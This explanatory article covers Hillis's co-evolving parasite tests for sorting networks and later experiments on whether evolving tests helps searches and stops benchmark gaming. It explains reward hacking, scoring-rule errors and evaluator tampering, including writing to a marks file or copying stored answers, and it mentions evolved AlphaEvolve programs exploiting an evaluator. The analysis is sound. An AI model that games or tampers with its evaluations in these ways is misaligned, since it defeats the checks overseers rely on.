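# Co-evolving tests and solutions: Hillis's parasite experiments and the gaming of fixed benchmarks

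## How can a search score well without solving the problem?

Evolutionary computation searches for solutions to a problem by repeated variation and selection. An ordinary evolutionary search scores candidate solutions on tests that are fixed or drawn at random from an unchanging source. A competitive co-evolutionary search evolves the tests as well, and a test scores highly when candidates fail it. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist at Thinking Machines Corporation, described an early case in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). He evolved sorting networks, which are fixed recipes for putting numbers in order, against a population of test cases, and got better networks than he had with ordinary tests. He called the networks hosts and the test cases parasites.

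The idea applies beyond sorting because every automatic search keeps whatever scores well, and a candidate can score well without the ability that the score is meant to measure. This is called gaming, or reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Neither term implies intent. A list of instructions with no goals can game a test if selection keeps it for a high score that doesn't reflect the ability being tested. Whether changing the tests helps depends on how the candidate got that score, and a network with four inputs is large enough to show when it helps and when it doesn't.

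### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works on a population, a collection of candidate solutions that usually starts out random. Hillis's populations ranged from 512 candidates to about a million. *Evolutionary Computing*, by Eiben and Schoenauer, describes the general scheme. The program scores every candidate, and selection gives the better-scoring ones a greater chance of having offspring. Recombination builds a new candidate from parts of two parents. With sorting networks, Hillis spliced the first part of one network onto the last part of another. Mutation makes a small random change, such as moving one step of a network. The program scores the offspring, which compete with the older candidates for places in the next generation, and it repeats this loop until it finds a solution or runs out of time.

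Eiben and Schoenauer point out that the score is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains, so it ought to cover everything that makes a solution good. They also put scoring at 99% of the total computation in most real-world problems. Because the program computes a score for every candidate in every generation, the score has to be quick to compute as well as thorough.

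Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, which meant scoring networks up to about 328 million times. Testing one network completely takes 65,536 trials, so complete testing throughout would have required about 21 trillion trials. With 20 tests per network, the total drops to about 6.6 billion. Hillis noted that the share of inputs a network sorts correctly is a convenient score partly because a random sample of tests approximates it.

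Newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, run the same loop to evolve computer programs, with a language model making the mutations. The user supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs each program and returns a number (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, drew millions of samples from a language model and needed an evaluation that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and each evaluation can take hours. The acceptable length of an evaluation therefore depends on the number of candidates, but there is still pressure to limit computation. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) adapts AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that shorten the text fed to a language model. Scoring every program on the full sample at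 each iteration would have taken too much computation, so only the most promising candidates received the full evaluation.

### Sorting networks and the zero-one principle

A sorting network consists of parallel channels, each carrying one value, and a fixed sequence of comparators. A comparator (i,j), with i smaller than j, compares the values on channels i and j and swaps them if the value on channel i is larger. Because the sequence never depends on the data, such networks are suitable for parallel hardware. Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2011), in *Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks*, mention graphics processors, switching circuits and shared memories.

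Here is a network for four inputs: (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3). The table follows the input 1010 through it.

| Step | Values on channels 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 1 0 |
| (1,2) | 0 1 1 0 |
| (3,4) | 0 1 0 1 |
| (1,3) | 0 1 0 1 |
| (2,4) | 0 1 0 1 |
| (2,3) | 0 0 1 1 |

In *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, Parberry explains layer by layer why the network sorts any input. The first two comparators order the values within each pair. The next two compare the pairs' minima with each other and their maxima with each other, which puts the smallest value on channel 1 and the largest on channel 4. The last comparator puts the two middle values in order. Five comparators is also the fewest that can sort four inputs. Other networks use six, but every comparator adds time or hardware, so designers look for networks with few comparators.

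A complete check of a comparator network with sixteen inputs needs only 2^16 = 65,536 tests, although sixteen different numbers have about 21 trillion possible orderings. By the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every string of 0s and 1s also correctly sorts every sequence of values, so the tests only need to cover those strings. A network with four inputs needs 16 tests.

Lang (1997), in *Sorting networks*, proves the principle by showing that any network that fails on ordinary numbers also fails on some string of 0s and 1s. If a network's output has a value b directly in front of a smaller one, we can replace every input value that is at least b with a 1 and every other value with a 0. This replacement never reverses the order of two values, so the comparators move the 0s and 1s along the same routes (a swap of two equal digits changes nothing). The output now has a 1 directly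 in front of a 0, so the network has failed to sort a binary string. A network that sorts every binary string therefore sorts every input.

A cleverer choice of tests can shrink the list only a little further. Strings that are already in order need no test, which leaves 2^n − n − 1 strings for n inputs, or 65,519 for 16. All of these are necessary, because for every unsorted string there is a network that sorts all the others and fails only on that one. Parberry uses such networks to show that verification is Co-NP complete, even for networks with few layers. This means that it is quick to confirm that a network fails on a given input, but no one knows a fast general method for showing that no such input exists. A computer can easily test one finished 16-input network on all 65,536 strings, but doing so for hundreds of millions of networks during a search takes a lot of computation. At 32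 inputs, even one network would need more than four billion tests.

### A network with its last step missing

Without its last comparator, (2,3), the four-input network still passes 12 of the 16 binary tests. It fails only on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010, the strings with exactly one 1 in each of the two pairs compared first. The four remaining comparators turn each of these into 0101, which has its middle two values in the wrong order.

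This network's score depends on the choice of tests, even though its flaw stays the same. It scores 75% on all 16 strings, but an empty network with no comparators would score 31%, because five of the strings start out in order. On the 11 unsorted strings it scores 64%. On the 24 orderings of four different numbers it sorts only 8, a score of 33%.

Suppose that a search scores each network on three random binary strings. Each string misses the flaw with probability 0.75, so all three miss it with probability 0.75^3, or about 42%. The broken network then gets full marks, as the correct one does. If the search also favours short networks, the broken one wins, because it has four comparators and the correct one has five. A single test chosen to expose the flaw, such as 0101, is enough to find it.

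If the search keeps the same three strings for the whole run and none of them exposes the flaw, the search never detects it. Drawing three new strings each generation makes the broken network lose marks in more than half of all generations, which gives selection a fair chance of removing it. Random testing is tolerable here because a quarter of all possible tests expose the flaw.

With 16 inputs, a network that fails on 10 of the 65,536 possible binary strings passes 20 random tests with probability (1 − 10/65,536)^20, about 99.7%. If the tests changed every generation, it would fail one roughly once in 330 generations and otherwise score the same as a perfect network. Adding more random tests improves detection only slowly, as the following probabilities show.

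| Random binary tests | Chance of missing a flaw on 10 strings | Chance of missing a flaw on 1 string |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 86% |
| 65,536 | 0.005% | 37% |

The last row assumes that draws can repeat. Testing each of the 65,536 strings once would take the same number of trials and be certain to find either flaw. Hillis saw a milder form of the problem in his own runs. After the first few generations, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests gave little information about which networks were better.

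This arithmetic doesn't apply to a hostile test, but someone or something has to find that test. A person can work out the bad strings by hand for a four-input network, but not for a large population of half-finished 16-input networks. Hillis gave the task to a second evolving population. Such a population would do little better than random tests if every network in a run failed on the same single string, because all other tests would score zero and no partial success would lead evolution towards the one that works. Hostile tests ought to do best where flaws are common enough for some test to find one by chance, or where a test that exposes one flaw resembles the tests that expose others.

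### Coverage gaps, scoring-rule errors and tampering

The broken network gets full marks because of a coverage gap, which is a flaw that the scoring rule would catch but that no test in use exposes. The scoring rule, which decides whether an output counts as right, works properly here and would mark the network's output for 0101 as a failure. Coverage gaps are likely wherever a search relies on a fixed evaluation, meaning a set of tests, or a source of random tests, that does not respond to the candidates. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a current example from geometry, in which AlphaEvolve scored its programs on a finite, unchanging list of test singularities (points where a shape is not smooth). A program can do well on every singularity in such a list and still fail on one outside it.

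A scoring-rule error occurs when the scoring rule accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one. Suppose the candidates for a sorting task are ordinary programs instead of networks, and the rule checks only that the output is in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always prints 0000 then passes every test, because the rule doesn't check that the output contains the same values as the input. Such errors do occur in practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, mentions evolved programs that got a high score by returning a type of data the evaluation function was not designed to handle.

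Tampering is gaming a test by changing or reading the evaluation system instead of answering the test. A program with no sorting method could still get a perfect score on a sorting test if it could write to the file that holds its marks or copy the expected answers from wherever the evaluator stores them. Designers can block some of these routes in advance. For example, AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function.

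Changing the test cases directly addresses only coverage gaps. A new input can expose a flaw that the old inputs missed, as 0101 does for the broken network. But if the scoring rule accepts 0000 as a sorted version of any input, a program that always outputs 0000 will pass every new test. So will a program that writes its own scores. New tests have some indirect effect on tampering because they can make a copied list of old answers useless, but not if the program can read the new answers too. Fixing scoring-rule errors requires a better rule, and preventing tampering requires an evaluator that candidates cannot access.

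Sorting networks rule out both of these. A comparator can only swap values, so a network's output is always a rearrangement of its input (Frăsinaru and Răschip, 2017, *An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem*). Checking that the output is in ascending order is therefore a complete and correct scoring rule for a network, although it is a bad one for a program. A network is also only a list of channel pairs, so it cannot open a file or change its score. Any benefit Hillis got from evolving his tests therefore came on a problem where an undeserved score could result only from a gap in test coverage.

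## What did Hillis build, and what did he find?

Hillis looked for a short sorting network with 16 inputs. Experts had already been wrong more than once about how short such a network could be. Hillis recounts that Bose and Nelson published a general method in 1962 that needed 65 comparators for 16 inputs, which they conjectured was the minimum. In 1964 Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63. Many people believed that was the minimum until 1969, when Shapiro found a network with 62 and Green later found one with 60. Green's network was still the record when Hillis wrote, although nobody had proved it optimal. Wolfram Science also lists 60 as the smallest number known.

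Hillis presented his results at a conference on emergent computation in Los Alamos in May 1989. Yaeger (1996), an Apple researcher in the audience, recorded the two main figures in *Notes from the Emergent Computation '89 conference*, 65 comparators without parasites and 61 with them. The paper came out in June 1990 in volume 42 of *Physica D*, which carried the conference proceedings. It was reprinted in the proceedings of a 1990 workshop, Langton (1992), *Artificial Life II*, so people often give it a later date. The book's copyright year is 1992, but the footer of another chapter, Ray (1991), has 1991.

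### Two chromosomes for every network

A program searching for a small sorting network can start with networks that sort correctly and try to shorten them, or start with short networks and try to make them sort better. Hillis rejected the first approach because almost any change to a working network breaks it. He took the second, but recognized that shortening a correct network that is slightly too long may be easier than repairing a short, faulty one, so he wanted the search to be able to pass through longer networks on its way to short ones.

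Hillis gave each individual two sets of genes, as most animals have. An individual had 15 pairs of chromosomes, and each chromosome was a string of 32 bits, or eight four-bit numbers. A four-bit number identifies one of the 16 channels, so two neighbouring numbers specify a comparator, and each chromosome holds four. Lining up the two chromosomes in every pair gives 60 sites with two entries each. The program read the sites in a fixed order to build the network, adding one comparator where the two entries matched and both where they differed.

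Mitchell illustrates this in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* with one pair of chromosomes, numbering the channels from 0 to 15. The pair differs at two of its four sites, so it contributes six comparators.

| Site | First chromosome | Second chromosome | Added to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11,5) | (11,5) | (11,5) |
| 2 | (7,9) | (2,7) | (7,9), (2,7) |
| 3 | (14,4) | (3,12) | (14,4), (3,12) |
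| 4 | (10,9) | (10,9) | (10,9) |

A network therefore has 60 comparators plus one for each site that differs, up to a maximum of 120. Hillis chose 60 so that an individual whose sites all agreed would be as short as Green's network. As Mitchell points out, the encoding can't produce anything shorter, so the search could at best match the record. A network of 65 comparators has five differing sites and a network of 61 has one, assuming Hillis included redundant comparators in his counts.

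He also gave the search a head start. Most of the smallest known networks for 16 inputs begin with the same 32 comparators, so he put these into the first eight chromosome pairs of every individual, with both entries agreeing. The other 28 sites started random. Mutation could still change the opening, but every individual began with more than half of a record-length network that people had designed. This is sensible if the aim is a good network, but it means the results don't show what evolution could find from scratch.

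### How one generation produced the next

In the runs without parasites, a network's score was the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. Only the better-scoring half of the population survived and could reproduce. Each survivor made a set of 15 chromosomes to pass on, one from each of its pairs. For each pair, the program chose a random crossover point and copied the entries before it from the first chromosome and those after it from the second. It then made random mutations at a rate of one per thousand sites. A child received one set from each of two parents, which gave it 15 full pairs.

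The individuals lived on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges were joined. They mated with others nearby, and their offspring replaced them. Hillis had found that mating nearby worked better than choosing mates at random from the whole population, because it let separate groups form in different parts of the grid. He ran the search on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer made by his company, with as many processors as there were networks in the population. It typically ran 100 to 1,000 generations a minute, so a run of 5,000 generations took 5 to 50 minutes.

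The score measured only how well a network sorted and did not reward shortness. Networks still became shorter because of how they inherited comparators. Suppose every comparator in a network is necessary for it to sort correctly, and the two entries at one of its sites differ. If two identical copies of this network mate, each passes on one entry for that site. The child gets both comparators only if its parents pass on different entries, which happens at most half the time. Otherwise it lacks a necessary comparator. If the network has five such sites, on five different chromosome pairs, at most one child in 32 inherits every comparator. Where both entries agree, every child inherits the comparator, barring mutation. Selection for correct sorting therefore indirectly favours individuals whose entries agree, and these individuals have shorter networks.

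### The runs without parasites

One good solution, or a few with equal scores, usually appeared early in a run, and variants of these spread until they made up most of the population. If there were several, each took over its own area of the grid. Crosses between two designs didn't work as sorting networks, so a strip of failed offspring separated the areas. Once these boundaries had formed, the population usually stopped improving. The best network had 65 comparators, the same number as Bose and Nelson had needed in 1962.

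Hillis called these results respectable but thought the search was wasting a great deal of computation, for two reasons. The first was that the population got stuck at local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist further away. Moving from one of these to a better solution usually required getting worse first, and selection removes whatever gets worse.

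The other reason was that the tests soon became too easy, which left selection with little to act on (Ray, 1996, *Coevolution*). Mitchell connects the two problems by pointing out that random tests stayed about equally difficult throughout a run, so nothing pushed the networks to abandon a strategy that was good enough. Hillis couldn't write harder tests in advance, because which tests are hard depends on which networks evolve. A test that separated good networks from bad ones in one part of the grid could be useless in another.

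### Adding the parasites

Hillis tried three remedies. He varied the test cases over time, varied them from place to place on the grid, and let them evolve. He described only the evolving tests in detail, because they gave the most interesting results.

In this version, a second population shared the grid with the networks. Each member of it, called a parasite, was a group of 10 to 20 test cases. The parasites went through the same cycle of selection, recombination and mutation as the networks. A network's score depended on how many tests it passed from the parasite at its grid location, and the parasite's score was the number of tests the network failed. Sharing the grid meant that tests could adapt to whichever network design was common nearby.

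The best network Hillis found this way had 61 comparators. That was fewer than the 65 from his own earlier runs, Batcher's 63 and Shapiro's 62, but one more than Green's 60. He wrote that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster than those without.

### Why Hillis thought the parasites helped

His first explanation was that parasites penalize common mistakes. When many networks share a flaw, a test that exposes it scores well across a large area, and copies of that test spread. The networks with the flaw then score lower and become rarer, which leaves space for other designs. Hillis compared this to waves of epidemic and immunity that keep the population changing.

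The four-input network from the previous section can show the effect on a small scale. The correct version is (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3). The table compares two faulty versions, each missing one comparator.

| Tests | Network without (2,3) | Network without (1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 binary strings | passes 12 | passes 13 |
| 1100, 1101, 1110 | passes 3 of 3 | passes 0 of 3 |
| 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | passes 0 of 4 | passes 4 of 4 |

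On random tests, the network without (1,3) does slightly better on average, so it tends to displace the other. If the tests evolve, the strings 1100, 1101 and 1110 spread as that network becomes common, because it fails all three. The rarer network passes them all, so it recovers. Once it becomes common itself, the tests in the bottom row start to spread and the advantage switches back. The correct network passes both groups of tests.

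Keeping both faulty networks in the population is useful because they can produce a correct one. Suppose each parent has matching chromosomes, so it passes on its four comparators intact. Their child's chromosomes differ at the third and fourth sites, so under Hillis's encoding its network is (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,4), (2,3). This network sorts every input, though one comparator is redundant. If random testing had eliminated one of the parents, the search would have needed a suitable mutation. Hillis's networks were much larger and could have many flaws at once, so his runs would not have been this simple.

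Yaeger describes a demonstration of the same explanation on a simpler problem, which Hillis gave at the 1989 conference. Each individual was a row of steps that went up or down, and the score favoured a steady climb. A row that climbed for a third of its length, dropped to the bottom and then repeated this twice scored almost as well as a full climb. Small changes made it worse, so populations got stuck there. Hillis then added parasites that fed on downward steps and weakened their hosts. Whenever one kind of row became common, the parasites multiplied and cut its numbers, then declined themselves. The population with parasites ended up with much better rows than the one without. In Yaeger's description the score already covered the entire row, so more efficient testing is unlikely to account for the gain, and the demonstration supports the first explanation independently of the second.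 However, Yaeger reports no figures, only animated maps of the two populations.

Hillis's second explanation was that evolved tests find more flaws per test. Only groups of tests that expose weaknesses become common, so each network needs to face just a few tests in each generation. Twenty random tests almost always miss a flaw that only a few strings expose, but a parasite that contains any one of those strings catches it every time. Hillis wrote that each generation took significantly less computation, which made longer runs practical. Longer runs were also more useful with parasites, because searches with a fixed score tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with parasites showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands.

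### A better search or a defence against gaming?

Hillis presented both effects as improvements to a search procedure. His abstract says that parasites keep the system from getting stuck at local maxima, and the body of the paper adds that they reduce the number of tests needed. He didn't claim that parasites prevent inflated scores, though later writers have read that into the experiment. For example, Hillis never uses the word "overfitting", which means fitting the tests used for scoring at the expense of performance on other inputs, but Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, writes that his first attempts suffered from it.

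The later reading has some basis in the paper. Tests that nearly every network passes can leave flaws undetected, so Hillis's complaint about easy tests is close to a complaint about gaps in coverage. But he objected to the wasted computation, and he didn't report that faulty networks were beating correct ones. To judge whether parasites prevent gaming, we would need to know how often each kind of run ended with a network that scored well on its own tests but failed others. Hillis reported only the length of the best sorting networks.

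His design also gave little advantage to networks with a hidden flaw. Wolfram Science notes that a network needs far fewer comparators if it is allowed to get even one binary string wrong. A search that rewarded short networks would therefore strongly favour ones that fail on a few rare inputs. Hillis's score did not reward shortness, and his encoding ruled out networks with fewer than 60 comparators. Inheritance favoured short networks, but only because it protected comparators that were useful for passing tests.

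Hillis came closest to a claim about reliability in a talk at the Artificial Life II workshop in February 1990. According to Yaeger (1990), in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, he observed that the best parasites also provide very adverse tests for the solution. He said that if aeroplanes flew based on sorting, he would rather fly on one that used the evolved algorithm than on one that used an algorithm he had written by hand. This argument is weak for a network with 16 inputs, because a computer can run all 65,536 binary tests to check that the network sorts correctly. It is stronger for programs that nobody can test completely, although parasites that defeated earlier candidates may still miss a flaw in the final one.

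### What the paper leaves out

The case for parasites rests mainly on the difference between 65 and 61, which is hard to judge from the paper. Hillis didn't say how many runs of each kind he made or how much their results varied. Each figure is the best from an unknown number of runs, and the best result tends to improve with more runs even if the method stays the same. He wrote that the runs with parasites were consistently better, but gave no averages or distributions to show by how much.

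Hillis also didn't compare the two methods at equal computation. The runs without parasites lasted up to 5,000 generations, while some of those with parasites went on for tens of thousands. He argued that the ordinary runs had stopped improving long before the end, in which case more generations might not have helped them. But the same computation could have been used for more tests per network or more separate runs, and he didn't report trying either. He also didn't say how many random tests each network faced in the ordinary runs, so we don't know how much testing the parasites saved. Nor did he explain how a parasite's chromosomes encoded its test cases, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

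Casas criticises the paper for these gaps. He expected tables and graphs comparing different settings of the algorithm, and he finds Hillis's observations intuitive and loose rather than rigorous. Mitchell is more favourable and considers the results a convincing example of what ideas from biology can offer. But she adds that nobody had yet shown that the method was useful beyond Hillis's own work, and that it was unclear whether it would scale to harder problems such as larger sorting networks.

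The most serious omission is the results of the other two remedies. Evolving the tests made them vary over time, differ from place to place, and become harder for the networks they tested. If varying the tests without making them harder for the networks had worked nearly as well, the arms race between networks and parasites would explain little of the improvement. By Mitchell's account, the ordinary runs already drew new random tests in every generation, so varying the tests over time must have meant something more, but Hillis didn't say what.

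Yaeger gives the only hint of a result, reporting that Hillis said in the 1990 talk that parasites had helped but varying how hospitable the environment was had not. Yaeger gives no numbers, and because Hillis was using the construction of crossword puzzles as his example at that point, it isn't clear that the remark applies to the sorting experiments.

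## Was it the parasites that made the difference?

Hillis's results can't show whether the parasites helped because they were adversarial, because they changed over time, or because each network faced only a few tests. Later researchers tried to separate these causes using a problem small enough to repeat the experiment many times.

Pagie and Hogeweg (1997) evolved programs that calculate a formula. Each program combines x, y and constants by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the aim is to reproduce this function:

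f(x, y) = 1/(1 + x^−4) + 1/(1 + y^−4)

The function's graph is a plateau with a height of almost 2, crossed by two trenches that meet in a deep hole at the centre. A test case is a point (x, y), and a program's error there is the distance between its output and the correct value. Both coordinates run from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.4, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 points. A program counts as correct if its error is at most 0.01 at all of them. Unlike Hillis's problem, this one is small enough for a search to test every program on all the points in each generation.

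Pagie and Hogeweg compared three ways of scoring the programs: on all 676 points, on a few random points, and on a few points that evolved as parasites. According to Williams's summary in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (2004), 9 of the 20 runs with parasites produced a correct program, compared with 7 of 20 with random points and none of the 20 with complete testing.

The difference between nine and seven could easily be chance, and Pagie and Hogeweg judged that, on this function, parasites were not much more efficient than random points. Testing a few points rather than all of them made the big difference. Pagie and Hogeweg concluded that sparse testing, which scores each program on only a small part of the test set, helps the search.

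### Why complete testing can hold a search back

Pagie and Hogeweg explained their result by saying that complete testing pushes a program to improve everywhere at once, while sparse testing lets it improve at some points before others. Two imperfect programs illustrate why this could matter. One calculates x/x + y/y, so it outputs 2 everywhere. The other calculates 1/(1 + x^−4), which is exactly the first half of the target.

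| | Outputs 2 everywhere | First half of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on all 676 points | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Error at the corner (5, 5) | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| Error near the centre, at (0.2, 0.2) | 2.00 | 0.002 |

The program with half the formula is much closer to a solution, because adding the same expression in y completes it. But it has a larger average error than the constant, since the correct value is above 1.7 at more than half of the points. Complete testing therefore ranks the constant higher in every generation. The ranking reverses if the tests come from the trench where y is close to 0, because the half-formula is almost exact there and the constant is wrong by 1 or more. A small random sample sometimes consists mostly of such points, and parasites gather at them whenever programs like the constant become common.

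### Five ways of choosing the tests

Williams repeated the experiment in his master's thesis, which Melanie Mitchell supervised, and added two more scoring methods. Each cell of a 50 by 50 grid with joined edges held one program and one parasite, which was a single point. The nine programs in each three-by-three neighbourhood competed for the middle cell. The best won with probability 1/2, the next best with 1/4, and so on. After that, 40% of the programs received a piece of a neighbour's program and 20% had a random mutation, while 10% of the parasites moved one step in x or y. A run succeeded if it produced a correct program that stayed in the population for at least 50 generations. Runs that hadn't succeeded stopped after 500 generations.

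With local parasites, a program's score was its average error on nine points, one from the parasite in its own cell and one from each of the eight parasites around it. A parasite's score was the error at its point of the program in its own cell, so a larger error was better for the parasite. The table compares this method with the other four. A solution is called exact if its average error on the complete set was below 10^−15, which means that the program had found the formula itself rather than an approximation.

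| Method | Tests per program per generation | Successful runs out of 50 | Exact solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local parasites | 9 | 39 (78%) | 25 |
| All parasites | 2,500 | 26 (52%) | 12 |
| Random points | 9 | 7 (14%) | 5 |
| Resource sharing | 676 | 6 (12%) | 1 |
| All points | 676 | 0 | 0 |

Sparse testing without parasites, using random points, succeeded 7 times, compared with 39 for local parasites and none for complete testing. Programs faced nine points with either random points or local parasites, so the number of tests can't explain the gap between those two methods. But with local parasites, programs in adjacent cells shared six of their nine tests, which made the competition between them fairly even. With random points, every program drew its own nine, so it could win by drawing easy ones. Some of the parasites' advantage may come from this fairer comparison. A version in which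 neighbours shared the same random points would have settled the question, but Williams didn't try one.

Scoring every program on all 2,500 parasites showed whether adversarial tests still help when they can't target nearby programs. Each parasite's score still depended on the program in its cell. Since there are only 676 points, many parasites shared a point, and points with more parasites carried more weight. This method succeeded in 26 runs, while testing on all 676 points with equal weight succeeded in none. Shifting weight towards the points that programs get wrong therefore helps even when tests are plentiful.

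Local parasites did better still, which Williams attributes to their ability to attack the weaknesses of particular neighbours. However, the version that tested solutions against all the parasites eliminated both sparse testing and locality, so we can't tell from his results how much each contributed.

Resource sharing counts a point as solved if a program's error there is at most 0.01, and splits the credit for each point equally among the programs that solve it. A program therefore earns more for solving points that few others solve, which keeps the population varied. Williams included this method because parasites also keep the population varied, which Hillis had thought was one reason for their success. In the example runs Williams examined, the programs differed widely in which points they solved, both with parasites and with resource sharing. But resource sharing rarely led to a correct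 program, so variety alone doesn't seem to be enough. The comparison isn't perfect, because resource sharing, unlike the other methods, gives no credit for near misses.

The parasites did behave roughly as Hillis had described, holding back any kind of program that started to take over the population. In one successful run, the parasites first gathered at the edges of the region, then at particular places in the corners and towards the centre. By the end they were all in the centre, where the programs had the most trouble.

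Extra computation can't explain the parasites' success here, though it might in Hillis's runs. Local parasites needed 22,500 tests per generation, compared with 1.69 million for complete testing and 6.25 million for all parasites. Local parasites and random points required the least computation, and all five methods had the same limit on generations.

This saving may not carry over to larger problems. Pagie and Hogeweg found that parasites worked best when the population was about as large as the complete set of tests. Hillis's main runs met this condition, with 65,536 networks and 65,536 binary tests. If the same rule applied to sorting networks with 32 inputs, parasites would work best with a population of about four billion.

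### Results that changed between the two studies

With parasites, 45% of Pagie and Hogeweg's runs succeeded in 1997, compared with 78% of Williams's. Williams traced the difference to the parasites' starting positions. Pagie and Hogeweg had started every parasite at (0.2, 0.2), near the bottom of the hole, while he scattered them at random over the 676 points. When he used their starting position, his success rate was comparable to theirs. The starting positions made a larger difference than switching from all parasites to local ones.

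The results for random points are harder to explain. Runs using them succeeded 35% of the time in 1997 but only 14% of the time in Williams's experiments. Starting positions can't be the reason, because the program draws new points in every generation. Williams went through the original algorithm in detail with Pagie's help and couldn't find the cause. The gap could be luck, since one at least this large would occur in about 9% of such comparisons if the true success rates were equal (by Fisher's exact test). But the programs also grew much larger in Williams's runs. With complete testing, the final programs had about 1,300 parts on average, compared with 68 in 1997. This suggests that the two implementations differed in some way he didn't identify.

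The estimated benefit of parasites depends heavily on the study. Parasites succeeded 1.3 times as often as random points in the 1997 study and 5.6 times as often in the 2004 study. With the 1997 starting position, Williams's parasites would have succeeded about three times as often as his random points. When Williams and Mitchell published the results in 2005, they acknowledged that the precise mechanisms were still not well understood.

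### The role of the grid

Parasites may need stable neighbourhoods to be useful. De Boer (2007) used the same target function on a grid of the same size in *The role of Speciation in Spatial Coevolutionary Function Approximation*. When programs and parasites stayed near their relatives, 27 of 30 runs succeeded. When he moved all of them to random cells after every generation, only 3 of 30 did. Both versions had evolving parasites, nine tests per program and competition between neighbours.

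In the undisturbed version, groups of parasites specialised in different parts of the problem and moved across the grid in waves. More than half of the parasites at a given location were the same from one generation to the next, so the programs had time to adapt to them. Several lines of descent usually survived side by side. Mixing the population made the parasites more varied, but the programs then kept adapting to the latest tests and losing their gains on earlier ones, a pattern known as Red Queen cycling.

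Parasites also need to be scored in a suitable way. De Boer tried a second target, x³ + y³ + 5x² + x, which rises steeply to 380 at the point (5, 5). Since errors can be largest there, all the parasites gathered in that corner. The programs then learned nothing about the rest of the function, and the settings that had worked in 90% of runs on the first target never found a solution. The search succeeded only after he measured each error relative to the correct value.

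### Better searching or protection against gaming?

These experiments show that parasites can help a search, but not that parasites prevent gaming. Complete testing couldn't be gamed here, because it included every point in the definition of a correct program. The exact formula would have had an average error of 0, so no other program could have beaten it. The search still failed to produce a correct program in all 50 of Williams's runs.

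The winning programs' scores in those runs accurately showed that the programs were wrong, but the search couldn't find anything better. Williams observed that exact solutions usually appeared in a sudden jump from a much worse program, while complete testing produced only small improvements to existing programs. Parasites helped by changing which imperfect programs survived long enough to lead to a solution, and a population can need this help even when its evaluation has no flaws.

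One of Pagie and Hogeweg's findings is closer to a claim about gaming. On a much denser set of points, programs evolved with sparse testing generalised better than those evolved with complete testing. The 676 points cover the whole task as defined, but a program could fit all of them and still be wrong in between. However, only sparse testing had produced correct programs, and a program with the exact formula is also right between the points. The better generalisation may therefore be another result of the better search.

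To test whether parasites prevent gaming, researchers need a task with a shortcut, a strategy that does well on ordinary tests without solving the problem. They also need an independent measure to tell when a high score comes from the shortcut. The cellular automata in Pagie and Mitchell's *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* meet both requirements, and the next section examines them.

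### Sorting networks after Hillis

Later searches found short sorting networks without parasites. Choi and Moon combined a quick estimate of a network's potential with a local search, and matched the best-known 16-input network, which is one comparator shorter than Hillis's. Like Hillis, they supplied the first 32 comparators in advance. In 1995 Juillé used a population-based search that built networks step by step, and set a new record of 45 comparators for 13 inputs. That is still the best-known size, according to Dobbelaere's online list of records, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*.

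Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, worked on larger networks. They used the problem's symmetry to divide it into easier subgoals, which gave them good starting networks. An evolutionary algorithm then learned which comparators tend to occur in minimal networks and used this to shorten the starting networks. For 20 inputs they reached 92 comparators, which Dobbelaere later reduced to 91.

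These methods differ from Hillis's in too many ways for a comparison to measure what his parasites contributed. Their results show only that a search can do as well or better without parasites.

Garbus, Willkens and colleagues (2024) did use parasites when they evolved 16-input networks in *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning*. They ran each version of their method 30 times, and the two better versions levelled off just above 70 comparators, worse than Hillis's 61. They wanted to save computation by using the results of relatives to predict how a network would do against a parasite. Every version included parasites, so the study can't show whether parasites helped, but it does suggest that Hillis's result depended on more than parasites. Their networks reproduced by mutation alone and could face parasites from the whole population, whereas Hillis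 used recombination, local matches and a ready-made opening.

Their score also rewarded short networks, unlike Hillis's. A network that sorted all the current parasites received a bonus, which rose from 0 for 120 comparators to a full point for 60. A short network with a flaw that no current parasite exposed would receive the same bonus as a correct network of that length. Because candidates can benefit from a coverage gap in this kind of search, it would be a better place than Hillis's experiment to study whether parasites close such gaps.

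Green's network is still the smallest known for 16 inputs, and *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks sorting 16* (Sergeev, 2018) credits van Voorhis with the one with the fewest layers. As of late 2025, Dobbelaere listed 57 comparators as the proven lower bound, so Hillis's network had at most four more comparators than the smallest possible one. Dobbelaere also found a 60-comparator network by computer search, and its last three layers turned out to be identical to Green's.

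A complete check is easy at this size, so poor testing doesn't explain the lack of progress since 1969. According to evolution.ml's *How Composite Novelty Overcomes Deception and Discovers Minimal Sorting Networks*, the difficulty is that a shorter network may be reachable only through worse ones, the same problem Hillis had met without parasites.

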